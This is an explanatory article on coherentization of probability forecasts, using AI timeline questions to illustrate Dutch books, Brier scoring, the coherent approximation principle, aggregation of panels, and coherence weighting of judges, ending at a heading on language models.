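# Coherentization of probability forecasts and inconsistent AI timeline questions

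## Coherent and incoherent forecasts

Coherentization replaces probability forecasts that contradict one another with the nearest set of forecasts that obeys the rules of probability. AI timelines are an obvious use for it, because people forecast logically dependent milestones in separate questions on forecasting sites and in surveys, and different people often answer each question.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual subject of AI timeline questions, can refer to several different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts, ranging from doing most economically valuable work at human level to automating AI research. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has one question on a "weakly general" AI system and another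 on a "general" system that must pass harder tests. Someone who answers the two in different weeks can easily give forecasts that are inconsistent with each other.

People also make incoherent forecasts about subjects other than AI. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college undergraduates for the chances of simple and complex weather events, and no student answered coherently.

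### The rules and what follows from them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the usual axioms of probability:

- No event has a probability below 0.
- Anything that is true as a matter of logic has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Every constraint on related forecasts follows from these rules. An event and its complement (the event not happening) exclude each other, and one of them must occur, so their probabilities sum to 1. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 must give no rain 0.3. If events exclude each other but don't cover every possibility, their probabilities can sum to less than 1, but never to more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster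 who puts the Democrats and the Republicans each at 60% to win the same presidential election.

For AI timelines the constraint that matters most concerns events that imply one another. Suppose event A cannot happen without event B. Then B can come about in two ways that exclude each other, with A or without it, and the third axiom gives

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) can be at most P(B). This is the implication constraint, which means that an event cannot be more probable than another event it implies.

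Some violations are harder to see because each pair of numbers is consistent. Hess and Levine (2024) point out in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) can never exceed 1, because it equals the probability of "warm or rainy", even if nobody asked for that forecast. A forecaster might assign 0.8 to warm weather, 0.7 to rain and 0.3 to both together. Each pair of numbers satisfies the implication constraint, but all three together imply a probability of 1.2 for "warm or rainy".

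*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a definition that covers all these cases. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution yields every number in the set. That distribution only has to exist, and need not be sensible or one that the forecaster had in mind.

### A sure loss

Suppose a forecaster gives "strong AI by 2030" a probability of 0.50 and "weak AI by 2030" a probability of 0.40. Suppose also that strong AI implies weak AI, meaning that any system that meets the definition of strong AI also meets the definition of weak AI. The implication constraint then requires the first probability to be no larger than the second, but it is larger by 0.10.

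A bettor can profit from a forecaster who gives strong AI a 0.50 probability of arriving by 2030 but weak AI only 0.40, if the forecaster will buy and sell tickets at those prices. One ticket pays 1 if strong AI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise, and a second ticket does the same for weak AI. The bettor sells the forecaster the strong ticket for 0.50 and buys the weak ticket for 0.40, keeping 0.10 up front. Any further payoff depends on which kinds of AI have arrived by 2030.

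| By 2030 | Bettor pays on the strong ticket | Bettor collects on the weak ticket | Bettor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI and weak AI have both arrived | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Only weak AI has arrived | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Neither has arrived | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The bettor gains at least 0.10 in every possible outcome, and the forecaster loses the same amount. These bets form a Dutch book, and the guaranteed gain equals the size of the violation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by dividing the guaranteed gain by the total amount staked. On this scale the forecaster scores 0.05, because the gain is 0.10 on two tickets with a stake of 1 each.

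The table has no row for strong AI without weak AI because the stipulation rules that outcome out. If it happened, the bettor would pay 1, collect nothing and end up 0.90 down. If the resolution criteria of two real questions let a system pass the harder test and fail the easier one, this outcome would be possible and the bettor would no longer have a sure gain.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that a finite set of forecasts is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Anyone who violates the probability axioms is therefore open to a Dutch book, and the recipe above shows how to build one for the implication constraint. The result also includes the converse, that anyone who obeys the axioms is safe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955. Without the converse, avoiding Dutch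 books would be a poor reason to be coherent, since coherent forecasters might be just as exposed.

The theorem is useful for long-range questions because one can apply it before they resolve. Finding the Dutch book against the hypothetical forecaster requires only the two probabilities and the fact that strong AI implies weak AI, not knowledge of what happens by 2030.

It seems best to read a Dutch book as a proof that a forecaster's probabilities cannot all be right together. Philosophers have argued for decades about how serious a fault it is to be open to one, and the objections collected in the Stanford entry are good ones if the argument is about money. A forecaster can decline to bet, and a bettor who took the opposite side of both trades would give the forecaster the sure gain. Most people who forecast AI have never offered to trade at their stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar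 say the same of language models, and treat the "profit" purely as a measure of incoherence.

Even as a diagnosis, a Dutch book has limits. The encyclopedia discusses a person who must quote odds on a logical truth without knowing it is one. Odds of one half expose this person to a sure loss but are still reasonable given the evidence. Someone who quotes incoherent odds on two AI milestones without having studied both definitions is in a similar position, having mainly failed to notice how the questions connect. A Dutch book also doesn't show which number is wrong. In the example, 0.50 may be too high, 0.40 may be too low, or both may be off.

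### Scoring forecasts, and why coherence is not accuracy

Accuracy is measured separately from coherence, and only once the outcomes are known. The standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) as a fair way to grade weather forecasts. He noted that the subject had been controversial for more than half a century. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For several events, one adds or averages the squared differences, and a lower score is better.

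Predd and colleagues consider two events, E and F, where E implies F. A forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. F then happens and E does not. The penalty is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for the forecast of E and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the forecast of F, a total of 0.37.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome encourages forecasters to report what they believe, whereas using the absolute difference can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that E has a probability of 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected squared penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. With the absolute difference, the expected penalty falls from 0.48 for announcing 0.6 to 0.47 for 0.65 and 0.40 for 1.

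*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Predd and colleagues use "proper" for the strict version. The Brier score is strictly proper. Properness also matters for coherence. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes de Finetti's second definition of coherence, which uses the Brier score instead of bets. Under this definition, a set of forecasts is coherent if no rival set is certain to get a better score.

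A coherent forecast can still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This view is absurd but coherent, because a probability distribution can put all its weight on one outcome. Similarly, suppose a second invented forecaster assigns probability 1 to both strong AI and weak AI by 2030. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, but if neither system has arrived by 2030, their total Brier score is 2, the worst possible for two events. The incoherent forecaster with 0.50 and 0.40 would score 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

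A forecaster may also appear coherent only because nobody asked enough questions. Any single probability for strong AI by 2030 is coherent by itself, and the first forecaster's incoherence became visible only with the question about weak AI. Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence can rise or stay level as one adds events to the set, but it can never fall.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether more coherent people are also more accurate. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked novices, occasional players and experts for probabilities in poker, and found that the more coherent groups and individuals were also more accurate. Earlier studies had found no such link, which is partly why the team ran an experiment with more statistical power.

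### From probabilities to dates

Timeline forecasts are usually cumulative, giving for each date the probability that the event has happened by then. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, found that the AI researchers' median probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist was 10% by 2030, 33% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 59% by 2060.

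A coherent cumulative forecast never falls as the date gets later. Anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040, so this is the implication constraint applied to one event at two dates. It also follows from the first axiom, because the difference between the two values is the probability that the event happens between those dates, which cannot be negative. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) tests language models with a similar rule, that a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year must not fall as the year gets later.

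The median date is the date at which the cumulative forecast reaches 50%. A forecaster who thinks it more likely than not that the event never happens has no median date. One can elicit a cumulative forecast by naming years and asking for probabilities, or by naming probabilities and asking for years. The two methods should logically give the same forecast, but in practice they may not. In the subjective-experience survey, the researchers' median probability for 2030 was 22% when the question named the year and 8% when it named the probability, although by 2050 the two methods agreed to within one percentage point.

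In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the second approach. They asked experts for the years by which "high-level machine intelligence" would exist with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. One group, labelled "AGI" in the results, gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2065.

The word "median" is used in two ways here. Each expert's 50% year is that expert's median date, and 2040 is the median of those dates across all respondents. Müller and Bostrom also report the mean, which was 2081 for the 50% year. Their means are always later than their medians because respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so there were outliers on the late side and none on the early side.

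If the harder milestone implies the easier one, the implication constraint applies at every date, so the cumulative forecast for the harder milestone may never exceed the one for the easier. The harder milestone therefore cannot have the earlier median date. The first invented forecaster also breaks this rule, giving strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 but weak AI only 40%, which puts the median date for weak AI later.

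Forecasts can be incoherent even when their median dates are in the right order. Suppose a third invented forecaster gives weak AI a probability of 0.50 by 2030 and 0.60 by 2040, and strong AI 0.50 by 2032 and 0.75 by 2040. The median date for weak AI comes first, but the curves cross after 2032, and a bettor who trades tickets for 2040 can lock in a gain of 0.15.

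## How incoherent forecasts are corrected, and what the mathematics guarantees

The usual way to repair incoherent forecasts is to change them as little as possible. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi made this into a rule, the coherent approximation principle (CAP). Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues write it as an optimization problem in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Given the stated forecasts q₁ to qₙ, one looks for the coherent forecasts p₁ to pₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

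(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

CAP also has a statistical justification. If a forecaster's true opinions are coherent, but each stated number contains an independent random error from the same bell curve, CAP finds the coherent forecasts most likely to lie behind the stated ones. Lindley, Tversky and Brown had already treated stated probabilities as noisy readings of a coherent set in 1979, but they wanted to reconcile a single judge's numbers, while Osherson and Vardi were trying to combine many judges.

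### Finding the nearest coherent forecasts

The two forecasts for 2030 can be plotted as a single point, with the probability of weak AI on the horizontal axis and that of strong AI on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0) if neither arrives, (1, 0) if only weak AI does, and (1, 1) if both do. Any coherent forecast is an average of these points weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, so the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast that gave weak AI 0.40 and strong AI 0.50 lies just outside the triangle, across the edge where the two probabilities are equal.

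With more events, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid in as many dimensions as there are forecasts. Hess and Levine show that each of its faces corresponds to one inequality. For "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the solid is a tetrahedron, and one of its four faces corresponds to the rule that "warm or rainy" cannot have a probability above 1. The earlier forecasts of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 break that rule by 0.2. CAP spreads the correction evenly, lowering "warm" to about 0.733 and "rainy" to 0.633, and raising "warm and rainy" to 0.367.

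There is always exactly one coherent set of forecasts nearest to the stated ones. If two were equally close, the set halfway between them would be closer. That set would also be coherent, because a polytope contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so neither of the original two could be the nearest.

In the AI example, the nearest point lies on the edge where both probabilities equal some number x. The sum (x − 0.50)² + (x − 0.40)² is smallest at x = 0.45, the average of the two forecasts, so CAP changes both to 0.45. CAP averages any two forecasts that violate an implication constraint, provided no other constraint affects the result. The forecaster whose curves crossed, with 0.75 for strong AI and 0.60 for weak AI by 2040, would get 0.675 for both.

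### The accuracy guarantee

The corrected forecasts get a better total Brier score than the original ones in all three outcomes.

| By 2030 | Original total (strong 0.50, weak 0.40) | Corrected total (both 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| Only weak AI has arrived | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Both have arrived | 0.61 | 0.605 |

This is an instance of a theorem that Predd and colleagues published in 2009, after a 2007 preprint. For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a strictly better total score in every possible outcome. No set of forecasts scores strictly better than a coherent set in every outcome, as in de Finetti's second definition of coherence. The theorem holds for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score.

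The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner of the polytope that represents what happened. Moving a forecast from outside the polytope to the nearest point on it brings it closer to every corner, so the score improves whatever happens. Hess and Levine give the minimum improvement, which for the Brier score is the sum of the squared changes. In this example the minimum is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and the score improves by exactly that amount if neither system arrives or if both do.

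So the guarantee is real, but in this example it is worth only about 1% of the score in two of the three outcomes. It also has limits that matter in practice:

- **It covers only the total.** If neither system arrives, the score for weak AI alone worsens from 0.16 to 0.2025. Someone who cares only about that question would have done better to leave the forecast alone.
- **It does not cover every coherent replacement.** Lowering strong AI to 0.40 and leaving weak AI where it was would also restore coherence. If both systems then arrived, the total would be 0.72, worse than the original 0.61.
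- **It depends on the assumed logical relation.** If strong AI arrived without weak AI, the original forecasts would score 0.41 and the corrected ones 0.505.

Corrections other than CAP's can also be guaranteed to improve on the original forecast. Predd and colleagues consider someone who gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55, although E implies F. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 for both, but 0.60 for E and 0.90 for F also scores better than the original in every outcome. Neither coherent pair beats the other in every outcome, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the smaller change is more accurate.

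### Other ways to measure distance

Squared distance is the same for a change from 0.20 to 0 as for a change from 0.70 to 0.50. Jones (2011) objects to this in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, with an example in which exactly one of three events must happen and experts give them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. CAP subtracts 0.2 from each, so an event that an expert thought fairly unlikely is now forecast as impossible. That expert would have accepted a bet on the event at odds of 4 to 1, but the corrected forecast implies refusing it at any odds.

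The main alternative is the binary Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one forecast is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the extra penalty that a forecaster should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule for announcing q when the true probability is p. Unlike squared distance, it changes if p and q trade places, and Hess and Levine call the swapped version the transpose. Jones proposes a KL correction in the transposed form. Both versions keep the unlikely event possible:

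| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecasts | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Binary KL | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Transposed binary KL | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two versions differ more clearly when several people forecast the same event. Hess and Levine show that binary KL then gives the geometric mean of their odds, while the transpose gives the ordinary average of their probabilities. The same rules apply to the 0.50/0.40 example because the correction makes the two forecasts equal. The odds are 1 and 2/3, with a geometric mean of about 0.816, so binary KL gives a probability of 0.4495 instead of the transpose's 0.45.

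The choice between squared distance and binary KL therefore hardly matters for probabilities in the middle of the range, but it matters more near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gave strong AI 0.10 and weak AI 0.01, squared distance would set both to 0.055 and binary KL would set both to about 0.032. Binary KL gives extreme forecasts more influence, which is a drawback when a forecast is exactly 0. It cannot move that forecast, so a single panel member who calls an event impossible sets the panel's combined probability to 0.

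Another reason to be wary of the transpose is that the accuracy guarantee doesn't cover it, as Pettigrew (2018) points out in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*. The guarantee applies when one minimizes the divergence from the coherent forecasts to the stated ones, as binary KL does, but not when one minimizes it in the other direction. Squared distance is the same in both directions, so it avoids the problem. However, Hess and Levine find that the transpose gives the maximum-likelihood answer when each expert's forecast is the frequency of an event in that expert's own independent trials and experts are weighted by their number of trials.

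### Panels, and judges who skip questions

For a panel, CAP pools all the judges' forecasts and finds the single coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from them. If every judge is coherent and answers every question, the result is the plain average, so CAP is more useful when some judges are incoherent or skip questions.

Predd and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on scalable algorithms with three judges who each answer two of three questions. Each judge is coherent, but the averages are not, because the average probability of "A and B" is higher than that of B. The last column shows the CAP solution.

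| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | no answer | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | no answer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | no answer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

For a panel, the guarantee applies to the judges' average score. Replacing every judge's forecasts with the pooled ones improves that average whatever the outcome, but it may worsen the best judge's score.

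One drawback of CAP is that it counts an opinion twice if a judge states it in two ways. Suppose one judge gives rain 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, so that the pooled forecast is 0.5. If the first judge adds that the chance of no rain is 0.6, the pooled forecast for rain drops to about 0.467, although this adds no information. Hess and Levine argue that a method for merging coherent experts should ignore such restatements. Simple CAP does not, so its pooled forecast depends on the choice of questions.

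### The cost of an exact answer

One can find the CAP solution for two or three forecasts by hand. Large panels are harder, because n basic yes-or-no events can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways. One stock-market data set in the scalable-algorithms paper has 30 basic events, which makes about a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give a fast way to solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. Osherson and Vardi's approximate search took hours on the stock-market data set.

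Predd and colleagues used a shortcut called alternating projections. They split the forecasts into small groups with an obvious logical connection, such as an event and its negation, or "A and B" with A and B separately. The program corrects one group at a time, starting from the latest numbers, and repeats the whole round until the numbers settle. No round can make the total Brier score worse. The program processed 1,598 stock forecasts in about 10 seconds on a 1 GHz computer, and needed no more than ten rounds on any of the five data sets.

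The program guarantees coherence only within each group. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and each pair has a probability of 0 of happening together. The forecasts for any two events are coherent, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But the probability that one of the three happens would have to be 1.5, which is impossible. A program that checks only pairs would still accept these forecasts. Where the constraints are inequalities, the simple version may also stop at a set of forecasts that satisfies all the group constraints but isn't the closest such set to the original forecasts.

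### Correcting before or after averaging

Judges' forecasts can be corrected before or after they are averaged. Pettigrew shows that the order makes no difference with squared distance and ordinary averaging, provided that the events form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must happen. In his example, Amira gives a flu pandemic in 2019 a probability of 0.5 and its absence 0.1, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Correcting each judge separately changes their pandemic forecasts to 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.46 with weights of 0.4 for Amira and 0.6 for Benito. Averaging first gives 0.32 for a pandemic and 0.40 for its absence, and adding 0.14 to each so that they sum to 1 also gives the pandemic 0.46.

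The order of correcting and averaging does matter if the two methods don't match. Minimizing a generalized form of KL divergence corrects forecasts over a partition by rescaling them until they sum to 1. Rescaling each judge's forecasts and then taking the ordinary average gives the pandemic a probability of about 0.483, while averaging first gives 0.444. The order doesn't matter when rescaling is combined with geometric pooling, which multiplies the judges' probabilities (each raised to the power of that judge's weight) and then rescales the results. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances, the order is irrelevant for ordinary averaging only with squared distance, and for geometric pooling only with generalized KL.

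These results don't carry over to an implication constraint, which is an inequality and so requires correcting some judges' forecasts but not others'. For example, the forecaster who gave 0.50 for strong AI and 0.40 for weak AI could be paired with a coherent forecaster who gave 0.20 and 0.50. Correcting first and then averaging gives 0.325 for strong AI and 0.475 for weak AI. Averaging first gives 0.35 and 0.45, which is already coherent, so CAP applied to the pooled forecasts leaves it unchanged. Neither answer is certain to score better, because both are coherent, but averaging first hides that one forecaster was incoherent.

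### How a coherent panel becomes incoherent

Ordinary averages of probabilities stay coherent if every judge is coherent and answers every question. Medians are less reliable. They do respect a simple implication constraint, because if every judge gives strong AI no more than weak AI, the median for strong AI cannot be the higher one. But they can fail when three or more forecasts have to fit together. Suppose three judges divide their probability among three periods for the arrival of strong AI:

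| | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2049 | 2050 or later, or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The medians leave 70% of the probability unaccounted for, though no judge has made a mistake.

Averages also fail to stay consistent when one quantity is the product of two others. Dietrich and List (2026) give an economic example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and each expert's GDP estimate equals the product of the other two. The average estimates are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which implies a GDP of €3,090 billion, but the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion. The medians are inconsistent too.

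Dietrich and List prove that this is hard to avoid once three or more quantities constrain one another. No rule can accept all consistent judgments, always return a consistent result, treat the judges equally and the competing answers neutrally, settle each question only from the answers to that question, and keep its result when another judge comes to agree with it. Of these conditions, settling each question separately seems the most reasonable to give up, since the answers to related questions are evidence too. CAP gives up this condition whenever it has to correct a panel's averages.

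### Conditional probabilities

Products also turn up in probability forecasts, as soon as someone asks for a conditional probability. If strong AI implies weak AI, then

P(strong) = P(weak) × P(strong, given weak).

Suppose one judge assigns probability 0.8 to weak AI, 0.5 to strong AI given weak AI, and 0.4 to strong AI. Another assigns 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. Each judge's forecasts are coherent, but their averages, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.21, are not, because 0.5 × 0.3 is 0.15.

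When one of the forecasts is a conditional probability, the coherent sets of forecasts lie on a curved surface, and a point halfway between two of them may not be coherent. The argument for a unique nearest point and the geometric argument for better accuracy therefore no longer hold. A conditional forecast also cannot be scored if its condition never occurs. Treating the conditional probability as fixed makes the problem linear again. If it is fixed at 0.5, for example, the probability of strong AI must be half that of weak AI. But then all the correction is made to the other two forecasts, which makes sense only if the conditional forecast is much more trustworthy than they are.

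Collins, Mandel and colleagues extended CAP to conditional probabilities in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, using nonlinear optimization software. They corrected the conditional and unconditional forecasts separately to keep the calculation manageable.

### Weighting judges by their coherence

Correcting a judge's forecasts also produces a measure of how incoherent they were. Collins and colleagues use how far the forecasts move, which is the square root of the sum that CAP minimizes and is 0 for a coherent judge. For the forecaster with 0.50 and 0.40, it is √0.005, or about 0.071.

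Coherence weighting uses this distance to decide how much each judge counts in an average. One of the formulas that Collins and colleagues compare, which comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, is

weight = e^(−β × distance).

The number β sets how severe the penalty is. At β = 0 all forecasters count equally, and at very high values only the most coherent ones count. With β = 10, the incoherent forecaster gets a weight of about 0.49, while the coherent forecaster who gave 0.20 and 0.50 gets 1. Averaging their corrected forecasts with these weights gives about 0.283 for strong AI and 0.483 for weak AI, compared with 0.325 and 0.475 under equal weights.

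No theorem guarantees that giving more weight to coherent forecasters improves accuracy. The method assumes that people who know a subject tend to contradict themselves less, which can fail. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question and its negation is perfectly coherent and gets full weight, and so does someone who is consistently certain of the wrong answer.

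## Tests on human judges and language models

Tests of coherentization measure two easily confused effects. Correcting each judge's forecasts can make them more accurate, and so can giving more weight to judges whose forecasts needed little correction. The accuracy theorem covers only correction, so experiments are needed to find out whether weighting helps.

### Gains from correcting forecasts

In the student weather experiment, Osherson and colleagues found coherent forecasts close to the students' own, and these were reliably more accurate by the Brier score. If the score covers every corrected forecast, the theorem guarantees some improvement, so such experiments are useful for measuring how large the improvement is.

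Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested coherentization on the probability judgments of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these a detained person had. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. Bayes' theorem gives 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31 if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

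The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in another, which had just taken a course in a standard intelligence technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. When the same analysts judged only whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were close to 1. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

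Correcting each analyst's four numbers cut the average absolute error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected forecasts of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%.

Much of this gain required no knowledge from the analysts. When Mandel and colleagues put random numbers through the same correction, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts' answers. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers about as much as that of real ones. But averaging over larger groups improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts, so it did bring out some real knowledge.

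In this experiment, dividing each analyst's probabilities by their total would have worked better than CAP, reducing the error to 0.13. This is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because there was only one problem with one set of correct answers.

Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, compared asking people for probabilities directly with asking them how likely events were relative to one another. The questions included both forecasts and events with known probabilities, and correcting for incoherence always improved accuracy.

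### Gains from weighting judges

Coherence weighting has a more mixed record. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues developed a method for combining forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, coherence weighting made the group forecasts in that paper more accurate on sports and economic questions.

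The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people, all on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) weighted these people by two measures of their likely credibility. They report that CAP with these weights produced significantly more accurate forecasts than CAP without them.

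The often-quoted figure of 30% combines both effects. It comes from Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, who corrected and weighted forecasts and found an improvement of up to 30% over a plain average. Their judges were 58 psychology students, who rated four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set of statements was:

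- Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Neil Armstrong was not the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon.
- Either Armstrong or Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to measure how much weighting contributed by itself. They first corrected every student's answers, then drew random groups of up to 100 students (allowing repeats) and compared weighted with unweighted averages. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4%.

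That figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of weighting. The correct answer to a factual question is 0 or 1, and absolute error can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Collins and colleagues note that heavy weighting often gave most of the weight to students who were both coherent and certain, which pushed the group's answers towards the extremes. Subtracting the 21.4% from the 30% also wouldn't give the effect of correction, because Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score.

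Weighting the intelligence analysts' estimates gave slightly worse results than a plain average, which Mandel and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that correction may already have achieved most of what weighting could, because their problem contained all the information needed to solve it. In questions like the moon-landing one, by contrast, weighting may also pick out the people who know the answer. Fan and colleagues found that the benefit of weighting depended on the method and was larger for the questions used to set the weights than for unrelated ones.

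### Why coherence can be a sign of knowledge

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations for why weighting works. One is that in some tasks, people get the right answer by following the rules of probability. They tested this with data from 2,858 people who were given some statistics about two species of turtle on a fictional island and had to work out others. Anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly would be both coherent and accurate. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%.

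In other tasks, coherence is only evidence that someone knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will give probabilities of 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are coherent because they are correct, even if the person has never heard of the rules of probability.

The effect of question order supports this second explanation. Thirty of the students saw one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic, while the other 28 rated all the statements on a topic together. Weighting helped more when the statements were far apart. With groups of only two students, it beat the plain average in at least 82% of the random draws, compared with at least 59% when the statements came together. A student who sees all the statements at once can make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon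 landing. This is much harder when the previous statement on the topic was some 60 questions ago, but a student who knows the answer will still be coherent.

Coherence on one topic should therefore be a poor guide to knowledge of another. Collins and colleagues tested this by weighting each student's answer on a topic by the student's average coherence on the other 59. The gains were small and uneven when related statements were far apart, and almost disappeared when they were together. On the turtle problems, coherence on one kind of question was more useful for weighting answers to another, presumably because both kinds required understanding Bayes' theorem.

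The main danger is a judge who is confident, coherent and wrong. Suppose one student is certain that Aldrin was first, and gives 0 for Armstrong, 1 for Aldrin and 1 for either. Another gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.95, which is a much better set of answers but slightly incoherent, since the first two add up to only 0.90. CAP changes the second student's probability for Armstrong to about 0.82. The group's probability then depends heavily on β, the severity of the penalty for incoherence:

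| Penalty | Weight of the mistaken student | Weight of the better-informed student | Group's probability for Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| β = 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| β = 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In the students' data, this kind of failure was rare enough that heavier penalties still reduced the average error, but they made weighting slightly less likely to beat the plain average in any particular draw.

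People who answer 0.5 to everything cause a similar problem. On the turtle problems, four people gave 0.5 for every estimate and so counted as coherent, with an average error of about 0.25. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and under the heaviest penalty, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task.

Karvetski and colleagues partly fixed this by leaving "Armstrong was not first" out of the coherence test. The student's remaining answers, 0.5 each for Armstrong, Aldrin and "either", are incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. They are about 0.29 from the nearest coherent answers, so with β = 10 the student gets a weight of only 0.06. No such remedy exists for confident mistakes, because no one can tell them from confident knowledge using the numbers alone.

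In several studies between 1987 and 1994, Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy, and concluded that differences in coherence might not predict accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that these studies had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably. They also object that the measure of coherence let opposite errors cancel out, while the measure of accuracy did not. For example, someone whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would seem coherent on average.

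These are good reasons not to treat the null results as evidence against a link, but they don't establish that one exists. Better evidence for a link comes from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, where the most accurate 2% of participants also did better than others on tests of logical coherence. General coherence therefore seems to have some relationship to accuracy, but in the students' data the relationship was too weak to be of much use for weighting.

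### Coherence and accuracy in language models

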